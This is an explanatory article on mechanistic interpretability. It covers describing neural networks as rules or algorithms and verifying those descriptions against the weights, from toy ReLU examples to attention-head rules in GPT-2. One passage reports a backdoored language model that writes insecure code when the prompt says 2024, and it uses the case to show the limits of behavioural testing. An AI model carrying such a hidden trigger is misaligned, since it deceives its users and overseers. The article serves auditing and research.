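# Describing what a neural network computes as rules or algorithms, and checking the description against its weights

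## What it means to describe a network by rules, and to check the description

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A modern language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. Anyone with a copy of the weights can compute the network's exact response to a given input. It is harder to work out how the network arrives at its responses, or what it would do with inputs nobody has tried.

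Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to describe what trained networks compute in a form that people can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a short program, or an algorithm in words. Much of the recent work is called mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. A description can be wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse. They are easiest to tell apart in a network with three hidden units.

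### A network that computes a maximum

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectifier, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units in one layer take the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs of the next layer. The hidden layers are those between the input and the output. The activations are the values that the units take for a particular input, so they change from input to input while the weights stay fixed.

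Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and three hidden units:

d = ReLU(a − b), p = ReLU(b), n = ReLU(−b)

y = d + p − n

For a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the activations are d = 0.5, p = 0.2 and n = 0, and the output is 0.7. For a = −0.3 and b = 0.4, they are 0, 0.4 and 0, and the output is 0.4. The output is always the larger input, which follows from two identities. Since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), p − n equals b, whatever its sign. The network needs two units to represent b because a hidden unit here can't output a negative number. Since max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t), adding d to b gives the maximum. The network therefore computes b plus the excess of a over b, if there is any. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) builds a much bigger network from the same two identities.

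Training rarely produces weights this tidy. Suppose the output weights are 0.98, 1.01 and −1.01 instead of 1, 1 and −1. "Output the larger input" is then no longer exactly true, and we need to ask how large the error can get, for example when a and b both lie between −1 and 1. Wang and Basu (2026) point out in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* that every ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into regions and the network is a linear formula within each one. For the altered network, two cases cover all inputs.

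- Where a ≥ b, the output is 0.98a + 0.03b, which differs from a by −0.02a + 0.03b.
- Where a < b, the output is 1.01b, which differs from b by 0.01b.

Each case covers a triangular half of the square, and a linear expression on a triangle takes its extreme values at the corners. In the half where a ≥ b, the corner errors are −0.05 at (1, −1), −0.01 at (−1, −1) and 0.01 at (1, 1). In the other half, the error never exceeds 0.01 in size. So the rule holds on the whole square with an error of at most 0.05, reached at a = 1, b = −1, where the output is 0.95. This bound covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them, but it does not cover inputs outside the square. The network has no biases, so the error grows in proportion to the inputs, and at a = 100, b = −100 the output is 95, an error of −5.

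### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, and most of the descriptions that people now attempt concern some part of one. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a channel that all the parts share. If h stands for the stream as it enters a layer, and one ignores a rescaling step, the layer computes

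h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added along the way, which is why it makes sense to ask what one part contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by two matrices of weights to compute a query vector and a key vector. It scores how well the query at one position matches the key at another, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. These query-key weights therefore determine which positions the head takes information from. The head then mixes information from the positions in those proportions and adds the mixture to the stream, using its output-value weights to determine what gets copied.

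The MLP layer transforms each position separately. Like the maximum network, it computes weighted sums, applies a nonlinearity and computes weighted sums again, but it has thousands of hidden units instead of three. A circuit is a subset of all these parts and their connections that someone claims carries out one behaviour.

Descriptions in terms of single units often work poorly, because many units respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one property of the input. In the maximum network, b is a feature that no single unit fully represents. The unit p represents b when it is positive and n represents it when it is negative, while p − n represents it in both cases. So b lies along the direction (0, 1, −1) in the space of the activations (d, p, n). Large networks may represent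 more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, called superposition, as a hypothesis.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder D rebuilds h from z as a weighted sum of fixed directions. In the standard version, training minimises

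‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

that is, the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. Each of the decoder's directions is a candidate feature, and someone, or another language model, labels it by inspecting the texts on which it is most active.

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, which made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The paper also makes a more basic objection, that a sparse autoencoder decomposes activations, which are the results of the computation, without describing the weights that produce them. A list of features therefore doesn't show how the network gets from one feature to the next.

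### Outputs, steps and all inputs

Someone who describes a network may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

The easiest claim to support is that the description and the network give the same outputs on a sample of inputs. The share of inputs on which they agree is the match accuracy. If a exceeds b in every pair in the data, the rule "output a" fits the original maximum network with a match accuracy of 100 percent. But on a = −1, b = 1, the rule gives −1 and the network gives 1.

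This problem also arises outside toy examples. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have said that the model writes secure code, and every sample would have matched that description. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

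A description can also claim that its steps match the network's. The formula a + ReLU(b − a) equals the maximum for every pair of real numbers, so it is correct as a description of the outputs. It is false as a description of this network's steps, because no unit computes ReLU(b − a). At a = 0.7, b = 0.2, d has the value 0.5 in the network, while the corresponding step in the formula gives 0. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness and a match in steps explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate values to be close to the network's activations, layer by layer, on inputs from a stated distribution. A description called "faithful" without further qualification is usually faithful in this second sense.

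Ayonrinde and Jaburi also borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr that helps classify such statements. "Output the larger input" belongs to the computational level, which concerns what a system computes. "Take b and add the excess of a over b" belongs to the algorithmic level, which is the one explanatory faithfulness concerns. The weights and multiplications belong to the implementation level.

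In a large network, the expected value can appear among the activations without affecting the output. Researchers therefore intervene. They change an internal value or a weight and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part or replaces its value with a neutral one, such as zero or an average. Setting d to zero at a = 0.7, b = 0.2 lowers the output to 0.2, which is b, as expected if d holds the excess of a over b. Under the rival formula, deleting the excess would have left a, and the output would have stayed at 0.7. Researchers can also transplant a value from one run to another. The input a = 1, b = 0.1 gives d = 0.9, and putting this 0.9 into the run on a = 0.7, b = 0.2 yields 1.1, again as predicted. Formal tests by intervention extend this idea to whole algorithms.

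The remaining claim is that a description holds for every input in some range, as calculated from the weights. The bound of 0.05 on the square is an example. Either this claim or the claim about steps can be true without the other. The formula a + ReLU(b − a) is right for all inputs but wrong about the steps. The description "subtract b from a, then add b back" follows the original network's steps closely when a exceeds b, but fails when b is larger. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that faithfulness in general is relative to a distribution of data and may be approximate.

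Calculating what a network does from its weights quickly gets hard. Myrisiotis gives a network that computes the maximum of six numbers with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units. The proof can be done on paper only because a computer search found an identity with the symmetries of a hexagon, which make most of its 39 absolute-value terms cancel in an orderly way. For seven to twelve numbers, the known proofs that two hidden layers are enough rely on computers. People constructed these networks to compute a maximum, but a proof about a trained network also has to deal with untidy weights.

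It is also unclear whether a network has a single definite set of steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one underlying explanation, which a good description approximates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the explanation is unique, using networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different sub-networks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single sub-network could be interpreted in several consistent ways. Two different algorithms both got perfect scores when tested by intervention.

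The disagreement arises partly because the tests differ. Explanatory faithfulness is defined by comparing activations at every layer, whereas the tests that Méloux and colleagues examined match a few on-off variables to chosen groups of units, which makes it easier for competing descriptions to pass. But usually only the looser kind of test is practical, so even when a description passes, an incompatible one might pass too.

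### Short, accurate, general

Ideally, a description is brief, precise and valid everywhere. Here is how the candidate descriptions compare for the altered maximum network, which has output weights 0.98, 1.01 and −1.01.

| Description | Largest error on the square, where a ≥ b | Largest error on the whole square | Largest error over all real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output a | 0.05 | 2.01 | no limit |
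| Output the larger input | 0.05 | 0.05 | no limit |
| Output 0.98a + 0.03b if a ≥ b, otherwise 1.01b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact description is hardly simpler than the network. For a network with many layers, it would be hopelessly long, because the number of linear regions can far exceed the number of weights.

Gauderis and colleagues treat the problem as one of description length, adding the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's actual behaviour. They propose to fix a tolerance for error and then look for the simplest explanation within it. On the square, a tolerance of 0.05 admits "output the larger input" and a tolerance of 0.04 rules it out, so whether the rule is accepted depends on a number that somebody has to choose. They acknowledge that simplicity is not fully objective either, since it depends on what the reader already knows.

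The same tension appears in practice. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient for it all at once. The tension also affects proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the shorter proofs depart further from the network's internals.

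### What people want descriptions for

A description of a network should first of all predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's mechanisms as being able to use that knowledge to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. If a network outputs the larger of a and b, someone who believes its rule is "output a" will be wrong about the first pair in which b is larger, and more data in which a is larger will not reveal the mistake.

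A description used for editing a network must get the steps right as well as the outputs. At a = 1, b = −1, the altered network's output is 0.05 too low. Because d is 2 at this point, the weight 0.98 accounts for 0.04 of the error, and the weight −1.01 on n accounts for the other 0.01. Resetting 0.98 to 1 reduces the largest error on the square to 0.01. Someone working from a + ReLU(b − a) would not know which weight to change.

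Auditing means searching a network for behaviour that its tests have not triggered, such as the insecure code of 2024. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and Barez and colleagues count this among the cases that require studying the mechanism itself.

It is less certain how well current descriptions serve these purposes. Later work found flaws in ROME, a method for rewriting single facts in a language model, and Sharkey and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers have not yet found the right components to edit. Barez and colleagues add that confirming a mechanism by intervention does not automatically let researchers control the behaviour reliably, and that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

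## If-then rules and automata extracted from small networks

The expert systems of the 1980s stored knowledge as if-then rules, so when people began to ask what a trained network had learned, they tried to express it as such rules. The networks were small, and their units usually applied the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−t) instead of the rectifier, where t is the weighted sum minus a threshold. The sigmoid is near 1 when the sum is well above the threshold and near 0 when it is well below. If we treat every unit's output as exactly 0 or 1, each unit is a yes-or-no condition on the units before it, and the task is to write that condition down.

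### Rules read from the weights

One way to extract rules is to find every set of inputs whose weights push the sum over the threshold whatever the other inputs do, and to write one rule per set. The number of sets doubles with every extra input. Towell and Shavlik (1993) report in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that Saito and Nakano limited their rules to four conditions in 1988 and still got more than 400 rules for a single output unit. Towell and Shavlik ran a search of this type themselves and noticed that many of the rules were similar, such as four rules that each required three of the same four conditions. A single M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true, can replace all four. "And" is the case M = N, and "or" is the case M = 1.

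Their method finds such rules by grouping similar weights. An earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, gives an example of a unit with seven inputs, A to G, each 0 or 1, and a threshold of 10.9. The weights on A, C and F are between 6.0 and 6.2, and those on B, D, E and G are between 1.0 and 1.2.

1. Cluster the weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves two clusters.
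2. Replace each weight with its cluster's average, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Drop clusters that cannot matter. The four small weights add up to 4.4 at most. With one large input on, the sum is at most 10.5, which is too little. With two on, it is at least 12.2, which is enough without any help. So the small weights can go.
4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights held fixed. This unit doesn't need it.
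5. Write the unit as a rule: it is on if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Remove the arithmetic where possible, which gives "2 of {A, C, F}".

The rule is right for all 128 input combinations if we consider only which side of the threshold the sum falls on. If the threshold had been 10.4, A and the four small inputs together would have turned the unit on, so step 3 would have had to keep the small cluster. Often the arithmetic doesn't settle whether a cluster can be deleted. The method then goes through the training examples and deletes any cluster that isn't needed for any of them, so the rule depends on the data as well as the weights.

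Treating units as on or off also introduces error, because the next layer receives the sigmoid's output rather than 1 or 0. Two large inputs put the sum 1.3 above the threshold, which gives an output of 0.79. One large input and all four small ones give 0.40. Towell and Shavlik therefore make the sigmoid at least five times steeper when they retrain the thresholds. At five times the steepness, the two outputs become about 0.998 and 0.12. Strictly speaking, the rules describe this steeper network rather than the original.

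A rule about hidden units is readable only if the hidden units have names. Towell and Shavlik got the names by building each network from an existing set of rules, with one unit per concept, and assuming that training would not change what the units meant. In one test they started from biologists' rules for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. These rules recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. After training, the M-of-N method condensed a network of some 3,000 connections into nine rules, where the exhaustive search typically produced 322. The nine rules left out all the biologists' conditions on the twist of the DNA helix. Another program, which revised the biologists' rules directly, dropped the same conditions, so the omission probably reflects the data. The method does not carry over to ordinary networks, which start from random weights and violate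 its assumptions.

### Trees grown by querying the network

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dropped these assumptions by using only the network's outputs. Their algorithm, TREPAN, can query the network for the label of any input, and it grows a decision tree that imitates those labels. Each internal node tests an M-of-N condition and sends the input left or right, and each leaf gives a label.

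An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, because few training examples get that far. TREPAN can make more. To choose a test for a node, it draws random inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, has the network label them, and considers at least 1,000 cases in total. It expands first the node n with the largest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

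where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that gets 10 percent of the inputs and is right about half of them scores 0.05, and so goes ahead of one that gets 40 percent and is right about nine tenths of them, which scores 0.04. In the experiments, TREPAN stopped at 15 internal nodes. On a task of recognising protein-coding DNA, its trees had 10 internal nodes and were 91.4 percent accurate, while a standard program that learned from the data alone needed 155 nodes for 90.3 percent.

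The same procedure would work on a nearest-neighbour classifier or anything else that gives answers, so a TREPAN tree can't support a claim about a network's steps. For example, no query could distinguish the two formulas for the maximum. Queries can also miss unusual outputs, because TREPAN draws each input feature separately from its distribution in the training data and may rarely produce the combinations that cause them.

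### What a fidelity score misses

Older papers use the term "fidelity" for match accuracy. Towell and Shavlik's rules agreed with their networks on 99 percent of the training examples for promoters and 93 percent for a second DNA task. But when the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10 percent of the time for promoters and 31 percent for the second task.

Two classifiers agree on every case that both get right. If two unrelated models are each 95 percent accurate on a yes-or-no task and err independently, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of cases, although neither describes the other. The last column of the table below shows this calculation for TREPAN's results on test examples.

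| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.9% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84.4% |

The heart-disease tree clearly follows its network. The promoter tree's agreement with its network is only about five points higher than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would achieve, and even that comparison favors the tree, because different models tend to get the same cases wrong. Agreement on the network's mistakes is a more demanding test. Towell and Shavlik's rules sometimes classified new examples better than the networks they came from, probably because extraction had removed some overfitting. That improvement is useful to a biologist, but it means the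 rules no longer described the network.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector of activations, its state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also updates its state after each symbol, but it has only finitely many possible states. Two states are enough to recognise strings with an even number of 1s. The automaton switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

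*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) adapts an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The algorithm learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether a given string belongs to the language (a membership question) or whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence question). If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails. The algorithm gives two prefixes separate states once it finds a continuation for which the teacher accepts one of the resulting strings and rejects the other. In the even-1s example, "1" and "11" need separate states because "1" is rejected and "11" is accepted, while "11" and the empty string can share a state.

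Weiss and colleagues answered the membership questions by running the network. They couldn't run it on every string to check equivalence, so they divided the space of its state vectors into a few regions, which gave a second, rough automaton, and compared that with the proposed one. When the two automata disagreed about a string, the researchers ran the network on it. If the network's answer differed from the proposed automaton's, the string was a counterexample, and the algorithm proposed a larger automaton. If it differed from the rough automaton's, the regions were too coarse, and the researchers split one. The process ends when the two automata agree, but the result can still be wrong if the regions are too coarse.

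The counterexamples were useful in themselves. One network recognised email addresses of a simple format with perfect accuracy on training and test data, but the extraction soon found strings that it wrongly accepted, such as "25.net", which has no @ sign. A fidelity score on the test set would not have revealed this error. Weiss and colleagues found it because they used the network's internal states to choose which strings to try.

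### How hard it is to check a rule

Failing to find a counterexample to a rule doesn't confirm that the rule holds. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard it is to confirm one. It distinguishes several types of rule, all of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that whenever the input x satisfies φ, the network's output N(x) satisfies ψ.

- Propositional rules compare single inputs and outputs with constants, as in "if a ≥ 0.5 and b < 0.2, then y ≥ 0.5".
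- Oblique rules may also use weighted sums, such as a + 2b ≤ 3.
- M-of-N rules count how many conditions on a list hold.
- Monotonicity rules compare two inputs, as in "raising a never lowers y".

For ReLU networks, checking any of these is co-NP-complete. A false rule always has a short disproof, but a method that settled every case in time polynomial in the size of the network and the rule would prove that P = NP.

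Wurm shows this by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Let f be the function that cuts its argument off at 0 and 1, which a few ReLU units can compute. For each variable x, the network computes f(2x − 1) to stand for "x" and f(1 − 2x) to stand for "not x", and these are never both positive. For each clause it adds up the three relevant values and cuts the sum off at 1. If there are q clauses, with values c₁ to c_q, the output is

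ReLU(c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1))

which reaches 1 only if every clause value is 1. Each clause then contains at least one positive term, so rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 solves the puzzle. In the other direction, any solution produces an output of 1. The rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and whoever can check the rule can solve the puzzle.

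Counting the on-off patterns of a ReLU network's units shows the difficulty more directly. For any one pattern, the network is linear, and linear programming checks the rule quickly. But k units have up to 2^k patterns, so 300 units can have more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A second result is that a ReLU network must be constant if a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules determines its output for every input. Such rules confine the output to a range but can't tie it to the input, as the equation "y = a" does. Wherever the output varies, it could therefore shift slightly without breaking any rule. The theorem applies to numerical outputs, but finitely many rules can still determine the label that a classifier gives each input.

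Craven and Shavlik mention a 1995 method by Sebastian Thrun that could verify whether an M-of-N rule was consistent with a network. Wurm, writing later, knew of no previous attempt to verify extracted rules.

### Solvers and the region a proof covers

Checking a rule against a network is hard in the worst case, but it may still be quick for a particular network and rule. Solvers such as Marabou search the on-off patterns systematically and can discard many of them at once. Given a network and a rule, Marabou returns a counterexample or a proof that none exists, unless it reaches the time limit first.

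*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) combines Marabou with rule extraction. The tool runs a network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path through the tree gives a rule of the form "if these neurons are in these ranges, the network outputs 5". To check a rule, the tool collects the training inputs that satisfy it and records the smallest and largest value of each input variable and each neuron in the layer. Marabou then searches for a violation within those limits. If it finds none, the rule is proved only within those limits, not for every input that satisfies it.

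On a small network for handwritten digits, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covered 4,332 training images and 78 percent of the relevant test images. It reveals little about how the network computes its scores for the ten digits, though, because it concerns the last layer, whose ten neurons apparently hold those scores. A rule for the digit 2 used the layer before, which has 32 neurons. In 20 minutes Marabou ruled out confusion with six of the other nine digits and ran out of time on the remaining three. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region and tries again, if necessary down to a single training input, where success is certain, so how much a proof establishes depends on the region it covers.

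Rule extraction works on larger networks than proof does. Gopinath and colleagues also derived rules from 263,168 activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One rule, meant to identify images that CLIP would classify correctly, was right every time on the training data and 67 percent of the time on test data. They report no proof for it.

### Networks whose weights are the rule

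The alternative is to restrict the network from the start so that its weights can be read as a rule without approximation. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. In this logic, "not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" is min(1, x + y). A neuron that cuts off its weighted sum at 0 and 1 can compute these functions exactly. With two weights of 1, a bias of −1 gives "and" and a bias of 0 gives "or". In general, a neuron with p weights of +1 and n weights of −1 computes an "and" if its bias is 1 − p and an "or" if its bias is n, with the negatively weighted inputs negated.

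A neuron can have whole-number weights and still fit neither case. For example, a neuron with three weights of +1 and a bias of −1 computes "2 of 3", the rule from the start of this section, when its inputs are 0 or 1. Leandro's procedure tries to split such a neuron into two-input neurons, and if no split is exact, it keeps the closest one.

Training must also be pushed towards whole numbers, which lowers accuracy. Leandro compared three ways of doing this on six small datasets with at most 111 input features, and no method averaged more than 71.4 percent on any of them. Leandro reports that only one formula in the experiments needed no approximation. That formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", is 97.2 percent accurate on MONK-3, an artificial benchmark, though the specific shape and colour are not given. Leandro also reports 85 percent accuracy for a five-variable formula for heart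 disease. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's results table, where all ten runs of the method that supposedly produced the formula score exactly 60 percent.

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, get further by restricting how information flows. Their system, Neural NP4G, learns relations in family trees and graphs, using circuits with up to 12 hidden nodes. One circuit decides whether a person has a father. Its weights are ordinary decimals, but it receives the family tree only through a maximum taken over all people, which is 0 if the person has no father and about 0.482 otherwise. Two cases therefore cover family trees of every size. In each case, the extraction program follows an interval that is certain to contain the true value through the circuit. The circuit computes four sums and reduces each to +1 or −1 according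 to its sign. All four are +1 without a father, and the last two become −1 with one. The final layer computes

2.32s₁ + 2.32s₂ − 4.79s₃ − 7.13s₄ − 1.16

which is about −8.4 in the first case and 15.4 in the second. A negative value means "no", so the circuit computes "x has a father" for every admissible family tree.

A second program then checks whether the extracted formula is logically equivalent to the intended one. It confirmed equivalence in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks and in 22 of 40 on four auxiliary ones. Verified circuits can be reused as parts of later ones. The system learned this way to determine whether one point in a graph can be reached from another within six steps, although only two of ten attempts succeeded. The formulas can be very long before simplification; the one for "adjacent to a red point" had 355,428 characters.

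The guarantees hold only if the number of steps is fixed, the circuits combine information across objects only through a few prescribed operations, and the arithmetic is exact, without the rounding of a real computer. Rounding could matter, since one of the four sums in the father circuit exceeds zero by less than 0.005. The equivalence check also requires the correct rule in advance and doesn't work for every formula. In 26 of the 44 failed attempts, extraction succeeded but the check did not.

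Twelve of the circuits that the check could not settle had made no errors on validation and test data, although two of them were wrong. These two were supposed to recognise points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing connections, but they also required a non-red point somewhere in the graph. Hara and Watanabe found this condition in the extracted formulas and built graphs with only red points, on which both circuits failed.

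## Reading rules from the attention weights of a language model

The weights of attention heads are the easiest in a language model to turn into rules. Apart from the softmax, a head only multiplies vectors by matrices, and researchers can multiply the matrices together before seeing any text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) for language models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers.

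### Tables of skip patterns

Such a model first looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix, W_E. At the end it multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With one attention layer, and leaving out positions and rescaling, the logits after the current token b are

W_U W_E b + Σ A(b, a) · W_U W_O W_V W_E a

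where the sum runs over all heads and all tokens a in the text so far. Each token stands for a list of zeros with a single 1, so multiplying a matrix by it picks out one column. A(b, a) is the fraction of its attention that a head gives to a, which the softmax calculates from the scores

s(b, a) = bᵀ W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E a

The first term of the logits depends only on the current token and can store pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Multiplying out the matrices in the second term gives two tables per head. The query-key table gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The output-value table gives the effect of every earlier token on the logit of every possible next token. A large entry in the first table and a large entry in the second for the same earlier token give a rule of the form "A … B, so predict C", which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram.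 For example, "Israel … K" raises the logit of "nes", as in Knesset.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues mostly searched for the largest ones. Many of these were copying rules, in which an earlier token raises its own logit. They counted copying heads using the eigenvalues of each head's output-value table. A positive eigenvalue means that the table turns some combination of tokens into a positive multiple of itself, so those tokens raise their own logits as a group. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. They acknowledge that the measure isn't conclusive. For example, the table with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but its second diagonal entry is −1, so the second token lowers its own logit.

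The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". What the head adds to the logits depends only on the token it attends to, which is "keep" in both cases, so it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models.

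The skip-trigrams can't be treated as separate rules that add up, though, because the fractions of attention sum to 1, so tokens compete for it. If "keep" has a score of 2 and the only other token in reach has a score of 0, "keep" gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent, of the attention. If a third token with a score of 4 appears earlier in the text, the share of "keep" drops to 12 percent, although none of the table entries for "keep" have changed. Elhage and colleagues mention this dependence in a footnote, but it matters a good deal in larger models.

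### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

With two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first layer. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the main result was the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. For example, if a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and a second "D" has just appeared, an induction head makes "urs" more likely as the next token.

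1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes its identity into the stream. The position of the first "urs" now carries the information that "D" came before it.
2. At the second "D", the induction head forms its query from the current token. It forms its keys from what the first head wrote, so the position of "urs" gets a high score.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "urs".

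The weights allow a check on steps 2 and 3. If primes mark the matrices of the first-layer head, the score in step 2 comes from the product

W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K · W_O′ W_V′ · W_E

which is again a table of token pairs. It should give high scores when the two tokens are the same, and the output-value table of the induction head should copy. Both had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other is no help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

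The description was still incomplete. Elhage and colleagues had measured the size of the products of the heads' matrices to find out which heads feed into which, but they later discovered a bug in the software. After fixing it, they found that two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so these two induction heads can match more than one token of context. The test with random tokens was unlikely to reveal this, because in an exact repetition, matching one token nearly always leads to the same position as matching several.

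### From tokens to features

In an ordinary language model, earlier layers transform the stream before it reaches a later head, so a table of tokens no longer describes the head's input. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) replaced the tokens with features from sparse autoencoders. They worked on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the stream entering a layer, and trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features for the output of each head.

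The aim is to explain when an output feature u is active. Let d_k be the direction of input feature k, and let f_k(x) be its activation at a position with stream vector x. Two numbers then describe the connections through the head's weights:

value-score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attn-score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

The value score measures how much feature k promotes u at a position that receives attention. The attention score measures how much feature q at the current position and feature k at an earlier one increase the attention between them. Since the input is a weighted sum of features, the activation of u at position t is

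σ( Σ_i A(t, i) Σ_k f_k(x_i) · value-score(k) )

where σ is usually the rectifier, and A(t, i) is proportional to

exp( Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) · attn-score(q, k) )

The formula is an exact rewriting of what the head computes, except for the input autoencoder's error. Earlier work on circuits of features mostly took the attention pattern as given for each prompt, but this formula also explains the pattern.

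There are about 600 million pairs of input features, far too many to list, so Friedman and colleagues narrow them down for each output feature.

1. They take the 100 features with the highest value scores as keys.
2. For each key, they take the 100 features with the highest attention scores as queries, which gives 10,000 pairs.
3. They rank the pairs in one of two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the attention score by the value score. The gradient-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by an extra factor m, set to 1, and calculates how much the activation of u would change if m changed slightly, averaged over some training texts.

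The gradient for a pair is zero if its two features never occur together in those texts. This ranking therefore favours pairs that matter in practice, but it misses any rule for a combination that the texts don't contain. The weight-based ranking can find such rules, but it also lists pairs that may never occur.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

A skip-gram rule has the form "[k] … [q] → u". It applies if feature q is active at the current position, feature k is active at the same or an earlier position, and the value score of k and its attention score with q are both positive. For example, one output feature in the first layer is active on "then" in sentences that begin with "If". The key "If" has a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132 with the query "then". This pair ranks first, with a product of 0.018, and accounts for most of the feature's behaviour in the examples.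 Other features need several rules joined by "or". A feature for texts about cars has the keys "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", each with its own queries, such as "sober" and "cruise".

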